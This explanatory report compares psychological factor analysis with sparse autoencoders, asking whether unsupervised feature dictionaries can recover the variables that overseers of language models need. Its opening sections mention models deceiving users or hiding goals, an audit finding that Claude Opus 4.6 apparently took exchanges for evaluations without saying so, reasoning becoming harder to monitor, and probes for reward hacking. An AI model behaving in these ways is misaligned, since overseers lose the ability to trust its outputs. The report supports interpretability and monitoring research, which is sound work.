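# Can Unsupervised Feature Dictionaries Find the Variables That AI Overseers Need?

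## What do factor analysis and sparse dictionaries have in common?

Factor analysis is a statistical method that psychologists invented in the early twentieth century to explain many measurements of a person, such as answers to a test, by a few variables that nobody can observe directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that re-describes long lists of uninterpretable numbers as combinations of recurring components. Researchers have applied SAEs to the numbers inside large language models since about 2023. An analyst can use either method without specifying in advance what to find, which makes both attractive to people who oversee AI systems and aren't sure what to look for.

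Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called the activation, which later layers use. An overseer, such as a developer, auditor or regulator, normally sees only the output, sometimes preceded by written reasoning. That output may look ordinary even if the model is deceiving its users or pursuing a goal it has not disclosed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case from the pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's tool translates activations into English. In some exchanges, the translations indicated that the model took the exchange for an evaluation, but its written output did not mention this.

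Written reasoning is also becoming less useful to overseers. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So one hope is to read the target variable, the property an overseer cares about, from the model's activations.

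### The factor model

Suppose 500 students take six tests: vocabulary, reading, spelling, arithmetic, algebra and geometry. The result is a table with 500 rows and six columns. Students who do well in vocabulary tend to do well in reading and spelling, and the three mathematics scores also rise and fall together. Factor analysis accounts for this by giving each student a position on a small number of unobserved variables, the factors, and writing the scores as

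x = Λf + ε

Here x holds one student's six scores, in standard deviations from the average, and f holds that student's factor values. The matrix Λ has a row for each test and a column for each factor, and its entries, called loadings, are the weights that link factors to tests. The term ε holds whatever is specific to a single test, including error. *Factor analysis through the lens of prediction* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions that the factors are independent and normally distributed, and that the noise is too, with a separate variance for each test. The model then implies that the covariances among the tests equal ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so anything two tests have in common must come from the factors.

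For example, suppose vocabulary, reading and spelling load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor and zero on another, while the mathematics tests load only on the second. The model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between vocabulary and reading, 0.48 between vocabulary and spelling, and zero between vocabulary and algebra. An analyst works in the opposite direction, starting with the correlations in the table and finding loadings that would produce them. The analyst then looks at which tests load on the first factor and decides to call it "verbal ability".

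A student's position on the factor, called the factor score, is also an estimate. With these loadings, the best estimate of the verbal factor is about 0.52 times the vocabulary score plus 0.32 times the reading score plus 0.22 times the spelling score. Because it uses only three tests, this estimate leaves about 23 percent of the factor's variance undetermined.

This is exploratory factor analysis (EFA), in which the analyst does not specify beforehand which tests belong to which factor. The analyst still has to choose how many factors to extract and which rotation to use, a rotation being one of many re-expressions of the same factors that fit the data equally well. Charles Spearman's general factor of cognitive ability and the "Big Five" description of personality are also based on this method. Rummel's *Understanding Factor Analysis* applies it to fourteen nations measured on ten characteristics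 in 1955. Four patterns (power, voting agreement with the United States, foreign conflict and international law) accounted for 80.1 percent of the variation in the data.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE rebuilds an activation h by an equation of nearly the same form:

h ≈ Dz + b

The columns of D are directions in the space of activations, and together they make up the dictionary. Each direction belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE, and z records how strongly each latent is active on the current token. The constant b is an offset. The values in z come from an encoder, which multiplies the activation by a second learned matrix, adds a constant and replaces every negative result with zero:

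z = ReLU(Eh + c)

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − (Dz + b)‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. Minimising it alone would be useless for interpretation, since an SAE with more latents than the activation has dimensions could copy the activation. The second term is an L1 penalty that grows in proportion to the strength of each active latent, so training favours dictionaries that can rebuild a typical activation from a handful of directions. The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking z and lengthening the directions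 to match. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty, and Templeton and colleagues used 5.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, enforce sparsity more directly. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents, so there is no sparsity penalty to tune.

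The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. One latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues call such units "features". It is safer to reserve that word for properties the model itself represents, because a latent may not capture one.

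A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates plus a constant. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as statements marked as deceptive or honest. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a probe tests whether a property named in advance is readable from the activations, whereas an SAE learns its directions from unlabelled data. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on a task.

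A probe needs labels, so researchers must start with a hypothesis about what to look for. EFA needs a table of answers and a number of factors, while an SAE needs a very large set of activations, a dictionary size and a sparsity setting. Researchers can use either EFA or an SAE without specifying what they are looking for, and they name the factors or features afterwards.

### Term for term

| Factor analysis | Sparse autoencoder | How well they match |
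|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Token in its context | Each supplies one row of data, but tokens from the same text are not independent |
| Test item | Activation coordinate | Each is one column of data, but a coordinate has no wording to read |
| Loadings of one factor | Decoder direction of one latent | Same place in the equation |
| Factor score | Latent activation | Each is an estimate for one row, but most latent activations are exactly zero |
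| Number of factors | Dictionary width | The analyst sets both |

*Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) treats factor analysis and sparse models as one family whose members differ in the distribution they assume for the unobserved variables. Factor analysis assumes a normal distribution, while sparse models assume one that puts substantial weight on zero. SAEs come from the sparse branch. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace them to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, which began in the study of vision and signals.

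Independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent directions, is a second link between the two fields. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) shows that Varimax, a popular rotation, makes factors approximately sparse, and notes that researchers on independent component analysis rediscovered some of the core techniques of factor analysis. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies independent component analysis to language model activations, as a less compute-intensive alternative to an SAE. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) also begins its treatment of modern networks with the linear factor model.

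Existing work also compares interpretability with the human sciences, but on other points. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a glossary that lists terms from the psychology of judgment alongside terms from interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on neuroscience for lessons about how to infer a mechanism from recordings. The analogy that pairs respondents with tokens and test items with coordinates is this report's own, as is the broader use of psychology's experience with factors to judge what dictionaries find.

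The technical literature may use "loading" differently from psychology. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes SAEs as a kind of matrix factorisation, uses it for the coefficients of each input, which psychologists would call scores.

### Where the comparison breaks

The most obvious difference is that EFA uses fewer factors than tests, while an SAE usually has far more latents than the activation has coordinates. With d tests and k factors, an EFA model has dk + d free parameters, compared with d(d + 1)/2 for an unrestricted covariance matrix, so it simplifies the data only when k is smaller than (d − 1)/2. By this count, six tests can support two factors but not three. An SAE simplifies by using only a few of its latents at a time.

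A list of numbers can hold more separate features than it has entries, which is called superposition. Take a single number h and two features that are each usually zero and otherwise positive, say "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog". Store them as h = f₁ − f₂. If they rarely occur together, a positive h means French and a negative h means a dog, so a reader that uses a ReLU to take the positive part for one and the negative part for the other will almost always be right. A linear reader does much worse. Shi and colleagues give its best possible score as half the variance of each feature, while the ReLU reader approaches a perfect score as the features become rarer. EFA has no counterpart to superposition because factor scores are linear in the answers.

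The two methods also treat the residual differently. Factor analysis assumes that the noise on each test is independent of the noise on the others, so the factors must explain every correlation between tests. The SAE's loss penalizes the total size of the reconstruction error but not correlations within it. That error can therefore have structure of its own, and it contained up to 35 percent of the variance in the Claude 3 Sonnet activations.

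Sparse dictionaries are trained on far more data than factor analysis typically uses, but they can still have too little data on properties that seldom occur in the training text. A psychologist typically has hundreds or thousands of respondents, while Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. For common patterns, this is probably an overwhelming advantage. But it amounts to 2,500 tokens per latent, and each latent is inactive on most tokens. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, fewer than 300 of the 34 million latents were active per token, so the average latent was active less than once in 110,000 tokens.

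Factors and latents are also named differently. A psychologist names a factor by reading the items that load on it, which are questions somebody wrote with a meaning in mind. The coordinates of an activation have no wording, so a researcher has to read the tokens on which a latent is most active and guess what they share. This is like naming a factor by interviewing the people who score highest on it.

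The last difference is an advantage for people who study networks, who can intervene directly on the variables they find. Rummel remarks that social scientists usually cannot manipulate their variables in a laboratory, and that factor analysis partly substitutes for the experiments they cannot run. For example, no one can raise a student's verbal factor by two units and hold everything else fixed. With a language model, a researcher can add a multiple of one latent's direction to the activation, let the computation continue and see how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues did this and found that the output changed in ways that fitted their interpretations of the latents. Hu and colleagues caution that such an effect shows that a component matters but doesn't settle what it does, since several accounts may predict the same change and later parts of a network can partly compensate for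 a disturbance. Intervention still provides a check on interpretations that psychometrics has mostly lacked.

### The hope for a complete list

The ambition of the earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet explains much of the later argument about dictionaries. That work rested on two hypotheses. One is that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in the space of activations. The other, superposition, is that networks fit in more of these directions than there are dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. If both hold, and if few concepts are active on any one token, a sparse dictionary looks like the right tool to recover the directions, and a big enough dictionary might recover all of them. Gao and colleagues likewise wrote that autoencoders must be very large "to recover all relevant features".

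A complete dictionary would be very useful to an overseer, who would not need to guess that a model had a particular hidden goal and then build a probe for it. The goal would already be in the dictionary, and the overseer would only need to label it. Templeton and colleagues found latents connected with deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bias and security holes in code. They warned against reading much into this, since a model can know about lying, or be able to lie, without lying to anyone.

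The list was also incomplete, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledged. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but about 65 percent of them stayed inactive over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million active. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts consistently need larger dictionaries before a latent for them appears. If a model seldom forms a deceptive plan in the text used to train the SAE, a latent for that plan is likely to be among the last to appear as dictionaries grow.

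Both of the best-known teams in the field have since moved away from full decomposition. Google DeepMind's interpretability group announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly and measure its progress on. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from taking whole models apart to work that should help safety within about eighteen months. This work includes monitors that check a model's activations for misbehaviour not stated in its output.

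## Can the data alone single out one set of factors?

An overseer who treats a latent as evidence about a model has to assume that its direction is not just an arbitrary choice among many equally good ones. This assumption fails in the simplest form of factor analysis, where very different sets of factors can produce exactly the same correlations. Statisticians call factors identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to order, sign and scale. Psychologists and statisticians argued for decades about which assumption could make factors identifiable. In practice, psychologists adopted sparsity, which is also the assumption behind sparse autoencoders.

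### Many sets of factors for one table of correlations

The factor model implies that the covariances among the tests equal ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, which turns or reflects the axes without stretching them, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Putting ΛQ in place of Λ gives

(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

The covariances and the fit stay the same. If the factor values also change from f to Qᵀf, each student's predicted scores stay the same too, because ΛQQᵀf = Λf.

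Suppose that vocabulary and reading load 0.8 on one factor, while arithmetic and algebra load 0.8 on another. (Four tests are too few for a real analysis with two factors, but they keep the arithmetic short.) Turning the axes by 45 degrees divides each 0.8 by √2 and spreads it over both factors:

| Test | Verbal | Mathematical | General | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
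| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With the verbal and mathematical factors, the correlation between vocabulary and reading is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and between vocabulary and arithmetic it is zero. The general and contrast factors give the same two correlations, as 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 respectively. An analyst using the verbal and mathematical factors would report two unrelated abilities, while one using the general and contrast factors would report that some students are better at everything and that, separately, some lean towards mathematics and others towards words. The correlations in the table fit both reports equally well.

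There are infinitely many other angles. With two factors, one angle is free. With k factors, k(k − 1)/2 angles are free, which is 45 for ten factors. Testing more students doesn't help. If the factors are independent and normally distributed, the turned factors are too, so both descriptions imply the same distribution of test scores.

### Simple structure and the objection to it

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist who developed factor analysis with several factors in the 1930s, proposed choosing the rotation that leaves as many loadings as possible at zero. He called the result simple structure. His rules require, for example, that each test have at least one zero loading and that few tests load on both factors in any pair. The idea is plausible because a vocabulary test probably doesn't draw on every mental ability.

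Thurstone rotated factors by hand and judged the result by eye. In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned the idea into a calculation called varimax. For d tests with loadings lᵢⱼ, it picks the rotation that maximises

V = Σⱼ [ (1/d) Σᵢ lᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/d) Σᵢ lᵢⱼ²)² ]

The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings of factor j, which is large when a factor has some big loadings and others near zero. In the example, the squared loadings of the verbal factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.1024. The mathematical factor has the same variance, so V is about 0.205. After the 45-degree turn, every squared loading is 0.32 and V is zero. Varimax therefore returns the verbal and mathematical factors.

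Many statisticians saw this as a preference for tidy descriptions. T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well under the normal model, and varimax returns an answer whether or not the data contain any simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, by Karl Rohe and Muzhe Zeng, quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's modern version of the complaint: if we can rotate factors without consequences, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Thurstone shared part of this worry. He inspected plots of the loadings before interpreting them, and wrote that when the points are spread evenly inside a circle, no placement of the axes is convincing.

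Zeros do settle the matter if the analyst knows where they are. Sturma, in *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, works through a case with five socio-economic measures and two factors. Population and employment load only on one factor, which also affects services. The square of population's loading on that factor must then equal

cov(population, employment) × cov(population, services) / cov(employment, services)

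All three covariances are observable, so they determine the loading except for its sign. But the analyst has to specify the pattern of zeros in advance, as in confirmatory factor analysis, and many patterns do not determine the loadings. Of 562 candidate patterns with at most seven measures and three factors, Sturma counts only 174 that do.

### Why heavy tails help

Rohe and Zeng argue that the objection to rotation depends on the normal distribution. They rely on James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem that normal variables are the only independent variables whose joint distribution looks the same after every rotation. If two independent factors are normal, a plot of one against the other is a round cloud with no preferred axes. If each factor is zero for most people and large for a few, the points form a cross. Turning the cross by 45 degrees gives an X, and the new coordinates are no longer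 independent, because when one is far from zero, the other usually is too.

Varimax can detect the difference through kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by its squared variance. A normal variable has a kurtosis of 3, and statisticians call a variable with a higher value leptokurtic, or loosely heavy-tailed. Suppose two independent factors have mean zero, variance one and kurtosis κ, and a rotated axis measures a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, with a₁² + a₂² = 1. A calculation in Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, shows that the kurtosis along this axis is

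3 + (κ − 3)(a₁⁴ + a₂⁴)

If κ is 9, the kurtosis is 9 along the original axes and 6 at 45 degrees. Mixing heavy-tailed factors always makes them look more normal, so a method that maximises fourth powers will undo the mixing. If κ is 3, the second term vanishes and every angle gives the same value, which is the case Anderson and Rubin had in mind.

Independent component analysis relies on the same fact. It can recover the components of a linear mixture, except for their order, sign and scale, if there are no more components than measurements and at most one component is normally distributed.

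Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment is leptokurtic if it is zero more than 5/6 of the time, but not always, whatever its other values are. For example, a feature that is present on one token in a hundred, always at the same strength, has a kurtosis of about 98. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was also checking, without knowing it, the condition that makes the rotation identifiable.

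Thurstone wanted zeros in the loadings, while an SAE has them in the scores, but the theory of Rohe and Zeng applies to both. The average latent in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries is zero far more than 5/6 of the time. If a model's own features are anywhere near this sparse, their directions are not arbitrary in the way that those of normally distributed factors are.

Training forces an SAE's latents to be sparse whether or not the features are, so the latents' sparsity isn't evidence that the features are sparse. Rohe and Zeng have better evidence in their example, a table recording which of 102,660 words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Before any rotation, plots of the components already showed streaks radiating from the centre, and varimax only lined them up with the axes.

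Later work has narrowed the result. Han and Zhang show that the number of rows varimax needs grows roughly as the square of the number of factors, and that it needs more if the tails are only slightly heavy. In *Beyond Vintage Rotation*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that for many sparse loading matrices the varimax optimum lies slightly away from the true loadings. This gap can be as large as the sampling error and cannot be estimated from the data, so varimax can give a good approximation without a valid confidence interval. Their proposed rotation criterion, which has a sharp peak at zero, removes the bias and allows correlated factors, which psychologists often prefer and varimax rules out.

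The features of a language model are surely correlated too. For example, a text about Wimbledon is usually about tennis. An SAE is supposed to find more factors than the data have columns, which neither varimax nor ordinary independent component analysis can do.

### More latents than dimensions

Consider activations with only two coordinates and a dictionary of four directions, each of length one:

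d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5

The activation (3, 3) equals both 3d₁ + 3d₂ and √5d₃ + √5d₄. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation perfectly, so a TopK autoencoder's loss is the same for either. An L1 penalty would be lower for the second code, whose strengths add up to about 4.5 rather than 6, but this has nothing to do with which directions the model uses. So even when the dictionary is known, the data may not determine which latents are active.

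The classical remedy is to require that small groups of directions be nearly perpendicular. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, is a simple measure of how badly a dictionary fails at this. In the example it is 0.89. The restricted isometry property is stronger. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every code z with few enough non-zero entries. If two codes with k active latents give the same activation, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and D maps it to zero. The left-hand inequality then forces the difference to be zero, provided the property holds for 2k entries. In the example, the difference is (3, 3, −√5, −√5), which is clearly not zero.

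*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a related condition based on the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Codes with k active latents are unique if the spark exceeds 2k. The four directions above have a spark of 3, which is enough for one active latent but not two. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible in general, and so is checking restricted isometry directly, because a dictionary of 4,096 directions contains about 10⁹⁶ groups of 40.

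Having well-separated directions is not enough to separate two features that always occur together. Suppose that in the training text a model represents "this statement is false" and "the speaker wants to mislead" on exactly the same tokens, always in the same proportion. One latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the activations as well as two latents would, and is sparser. If the proportion varies, the SAE needs two latents, but many pairs of directions in the same plane can reconstruct the activations, so the rotation problem recurs within that plane. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. An overseer who cares about intent but not about falsehood would need examples in which one occurs without the other.

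Theorems that guarantee recovery therefore restrict how features occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) assumes that features are nearly perpendicular and that only a few are active on each token. It also requires that the share of any feature's tokens on which another given feature appears be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In the paper's synthetic test, with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the overlap approached this threshold, about 6 percent. With a million features, the threshold would be 0.1 percent. Any pair in which one concept is a special case of the other, such as "Wimbledon" and "tennis", violates this requirement.

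Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is an exact combination of at most K features, that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of restricted isometry, and that inputs exist for every combination of K features. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many latents on some inputs. They also prove that dictionaries too small to hold every feature approximately recover the most common ones first, even when some features are special cases of others. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70 percent of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. This supports the theory for common features, and the theory would explain why rarer concepts needed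 larger dictionaries in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Such assumptions are hard to check in a language model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that other recent recovery proofs for SAEs also depend on specific assumptions about how sparse the data are. It studies what the best dictionary looks like without those assumptions.

### Making SAEs more identifiable

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if two training runs on the same data give nearly the same dictionary and latent values, up to order and sign. This is a more modest goal than finding the true features, and researchers can check it without knowing what those features are.

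They start with an impossibility theorem, built from a plane with four directions much like the example above. It proves that there is a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. So two runs can learn the same dictionary and still activate different latents on the same input. The theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs resemble this dictionary.

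Their positive theorem gives conditions under which two runs must agree:

- Restricted isometry holds for the latents active on any two inputs taken together. This is much weaker than the classical property because it ignores combinations that never occur.
- For each latent, some pair of inputs has that latent in common and no other. Any two latents must also sometimes occur apart.
- The strengths of the active latents vary freely enough to reveal every dimension of the space they span.
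- Reconstruction error is small on every input.

The proof also needs technical conditions, such as bounded activations. Nelson and colleagues formalised it in Lean, a proof-checking language, with help from GPT-6 Astra. In doing so, they found that their original condition on strengths was too weak, and replaced it.

The proof matches groups of latents before it matches individual ones. When reconstruction error is small and the latents' directions are well separated, each group of latents active together in one SAE spans nearly the same space as one group in the other. If two groups in the first SAE share only latent i, their counterparts in the second must also share exactly one latent, which is the match for i. The mismatch between paired latents shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. This argument fails for latents that always occur together, because no two groups share just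 one of them.

The proposed identifiable SAE, or iSAE, changes the TopK design in two ways. It lets latents take negative values, so the dictionary doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions, and it adds a training penalty for violating restricted isometry. AbsTopK makes only the first change. Another variant, iSAE-ME, replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times.

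Nelson and colleagues tested all of these on synthetic data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The Pythia SAEs also had 4,096 latents, with 40 active per token. They paired the latents of two runs, then measured the average cosine between paired directions and the overlap between the sets of active latents (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either). They also ran sparse probing, which tests how well an SAE recovers concepts researchers specified in advance.

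| SAE | Synthetic: cosine | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.909 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.906 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.907 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.908 |

The synthetic columns are for randomly chosen directions. With clustered directions, which are harder to tell apart, the overlap for iSAE-ME fell to 0.873, still far above TopK's 0.149. When the data really are sparse combinations of fixed directions and the encoder is good enough, an SAE can learn almost the same features each time it is trained.

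The language model results are much less tidy. An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share roughly 23 of their 40 active latents. This rises to about 28 with iSAE and 31 with AbsTopK, so most of the gain comes from allowing negative values, and the restricted isometry penalty reduces it. The encoder that worked almost perfectly on synthetic data does slightly worse than plain TopK, although it has the lowest reconstruction error of the four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mostly from optimisation. The experiment also doesn't rule out that Pythia's activations are not sparse combinations of 4,096 directions.

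The last column matters most to an overseer. The share of latents that two runs have in common changed considerably, but accuracy on concepts named in advance hardly changed (0.909 for TopK and 0.907 for iSAE). This probing test may be too easy to reveal a difference, since all four SAEs score about 0.91. On a test of removing spurious correlations, TopK scored 0.381 and iSAE 0.348, although Nelson and colleagues think this test may favour TopK. On this evidence, making a dictionary more stable did not make it better at capturing the concepts people had asked about. Apparently, quite different sets of latents can carry the same information about a concept.

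### When the mixing is not linear

Every guarantee so far assumes that factors or features combine by addition. Without some such restriction, even heavy tails don't single out one set of factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) considers methods that try to learn one variable for each independent cause of variation in the data, such as an object's shape or position in an image. It proves that for any set of independent continuous variables, there are infinitely many other sets with the same distribution in which every variable depends on all the originals.

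One way to construct such a set is to stretch each variable until it is normally distributed, rotate the stretched variables together, and then reverse the stretching. The new variables are independent and have the original distributions, but each one mixes all of the old ones. A flexible enough network can generate the same images from either set, so we can't tell from the images alone which set is right. This doesn't contradict Maxwell's theorem, which is about rotation without the stretching.

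Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings for each, 50 seeds (random starting points for training) and seven image datasets. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in how well the models separated the true causes. Method and setting together explained 59 percent, and the rest was due to the seed. No score computed without labels reliably picked out the good models. Settings that worked on one dataset helped little on another. When both the dataset and the measure of success were new, models with those settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9 percent of the time.

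These were small image models with nonlinear decoders, so we can infer little about SAEs from their numbers. The theorem also doesn't rule out success when the data have a structure that the method assumes. An SAE assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Whether a language model's activations have that structure is an empirical question, and the Pythia results suggest that low reconstruction error isn't enough to answer it.

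### Three different claims about a dictionary

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a method that gives the same representation in every run and a method that recovers the variables that generated the data. Oversight involves three separate claims about a dictionary: that it is reproducible, that it matches the model's own features, and that it contains the target variable. The third is separate from the second because a model's own variables may not be the ones a person needs to know about.

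Reproducibility is the easiest to test, since researchers can train the SAE again and compare. But a reproducible dictionary may be wrong in the same way each time. If falsehood and intent to mislead always occur together, every run may merge them into one latent. In the example with four directions, training with an L1 penalty would yield d₃ and d₄ in every run, even if the model used d₁ and d₂. Disagreement between runs is more informative, because two dictionaries that decompose the same activations differently can't both be the list of factors the model uses, unless each has found a different part of a longer list.

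Checking a dictionary against the model's own features is harder, because researchers have the correct list of features only for synthetic data. They can partly check a dictionary by intervening on its latents, but only one latent at a time.

Even a perfect list of the model's features might not include the target variable. People made the category "deceptive" for their own purposes, and a model may have several features that each cover some of the cases instead of a single feature for all of them. Conversely, an overseer may be able to read the target variable from a dictionary that is neither reproducible nor faithful to the model. The TopK score of 0.909 suggests this for the concepts in that test. Someone has to name the target variable and label examples of it before anyone can check whether a dictionary contains it.

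## How far do the analyst's choices decide what is found?

Even when the data could determine the factors, an analyst must decide what to measure, how many factors to extract, whether they may correlate and how to rotate them. Training an SAE requires similar decisions about the dictionary's width, the number of active latents, the activation function and the training text. A 1967 experiment in which the true factors were known, and a 2003 reply to it, show how much such decisions can matter.

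### Sixty-three metal boxes

*Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) describes a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, whose employer has received 63 boxes made of unfamiliar metals. Swift knows some factor analysis but no geometry or metallurgy. His staff take 11 measurements of each box. Five are basic: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The other six follow from these. For example, volume is thickness times width times length, and weight is volume times density.

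Armstrong drew the dimensions at random, with thickness and width between 1 and 4 and length between 1 and 6. No box was thicker than it was wide, or wider than it was long. There were seven boxes of each of nine metals, including aluminum, lead and gold.

Swift followed common practice. He computed principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the measurements that capture as much of their variance as possible. He kept every component with more variance than a single measurement, rotated them while keeping them uncorrelated, and interpreted only loadings of at least 0.7. He named the three resulting components compactness, intensity and shortness. The table shows the high loadings, without their signs, from this analysis and from a second attempt in which he kept four components.

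| Measurement | Three components | Four components |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness | Compactness 0.94 | Thickness 0.96 |
| Width | Compactness 0.74 | Width 0.90 |
| Length | Shortness 0.95 | Length 0.99 |
| Volume | Compactness 0.93 | Thickness 0.85 |
| Surface area | Compactness 0.86 | Thickness 0.73 |
| Weight | Compactness 0.72 | Thickness 0.71 |
| Total edge length | Compactness 0.70 | None |
| Cross-sectional area | Shortness 0.74 | Width 0.72 |
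| Internal diagonal | Shortness 0.88 | Length 0.84 |
| Density | Intensity 0.96 | Intensity 0.96 |
| Cost per pound | Intensity 0.92 | Intensity 0.93 |

The three components explained 90.7 percent of the variance but matched the five basic quantities badly. The four-component solution is much better because it separates thickness, width and length. Armstrong points out that it looks better to readers because they already know the answer. Swift had no theory of boxes, so he had no reason to prefer it.

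Neither solution separates density from cost per pound. These two properties depend only on the metal, so the 63 boxes contain just nine distinct pairs of values, and gold is both the densest and the most expensive of the nine metals. The staff recorded weight, which combines density with volume, but no other measurement that depends on cost per pound, such as the price of a whole box.

Swift then added nine more properties of the metals, such as hardness and melting point. He got five components, which explained almost 90 percent of the variance. He called them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Density and cost per pound still fell in the same component. Armstrong concluded that factor analysis can help evaluate a theory stated in advance, but that without one "the world will soon be overrun by hypotheses".

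### A better analysis of the boxes

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift’s Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blamed the analyst rather than the method. They listed six faults:

- Swift used principal components, which mix the variance that measurements share with the variance specific to each one. A factor model keeps them apart.
- He chose the number of components by a poor rule.
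- He forced the components to be uncorrelated. Armstrong's rules for drawing the dimensions made them correlated, and in 10,000 simulated boxes the correlation between thickness and width was 0.60.
- He ignored every loading below 0.7.
- He had only one measurement for cost per pound and two for density. Preacher and MacCallum cite a 1999 recommendation by Fabrigar and colleagues to use at least four for each factor.
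- He included products such as volume, although the factor model assumes that each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors.

The original data were unavailable, so they used a correlation matrix that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker had generated by similar rules. Swift's methods gave nearly the same loadings on this matrix as Armstrong had reported. Preacher and MacCallum then fitted a factor model with four factors and allowed the factors to correlate:

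| Measurement | Thickness | Width | Length | Density and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
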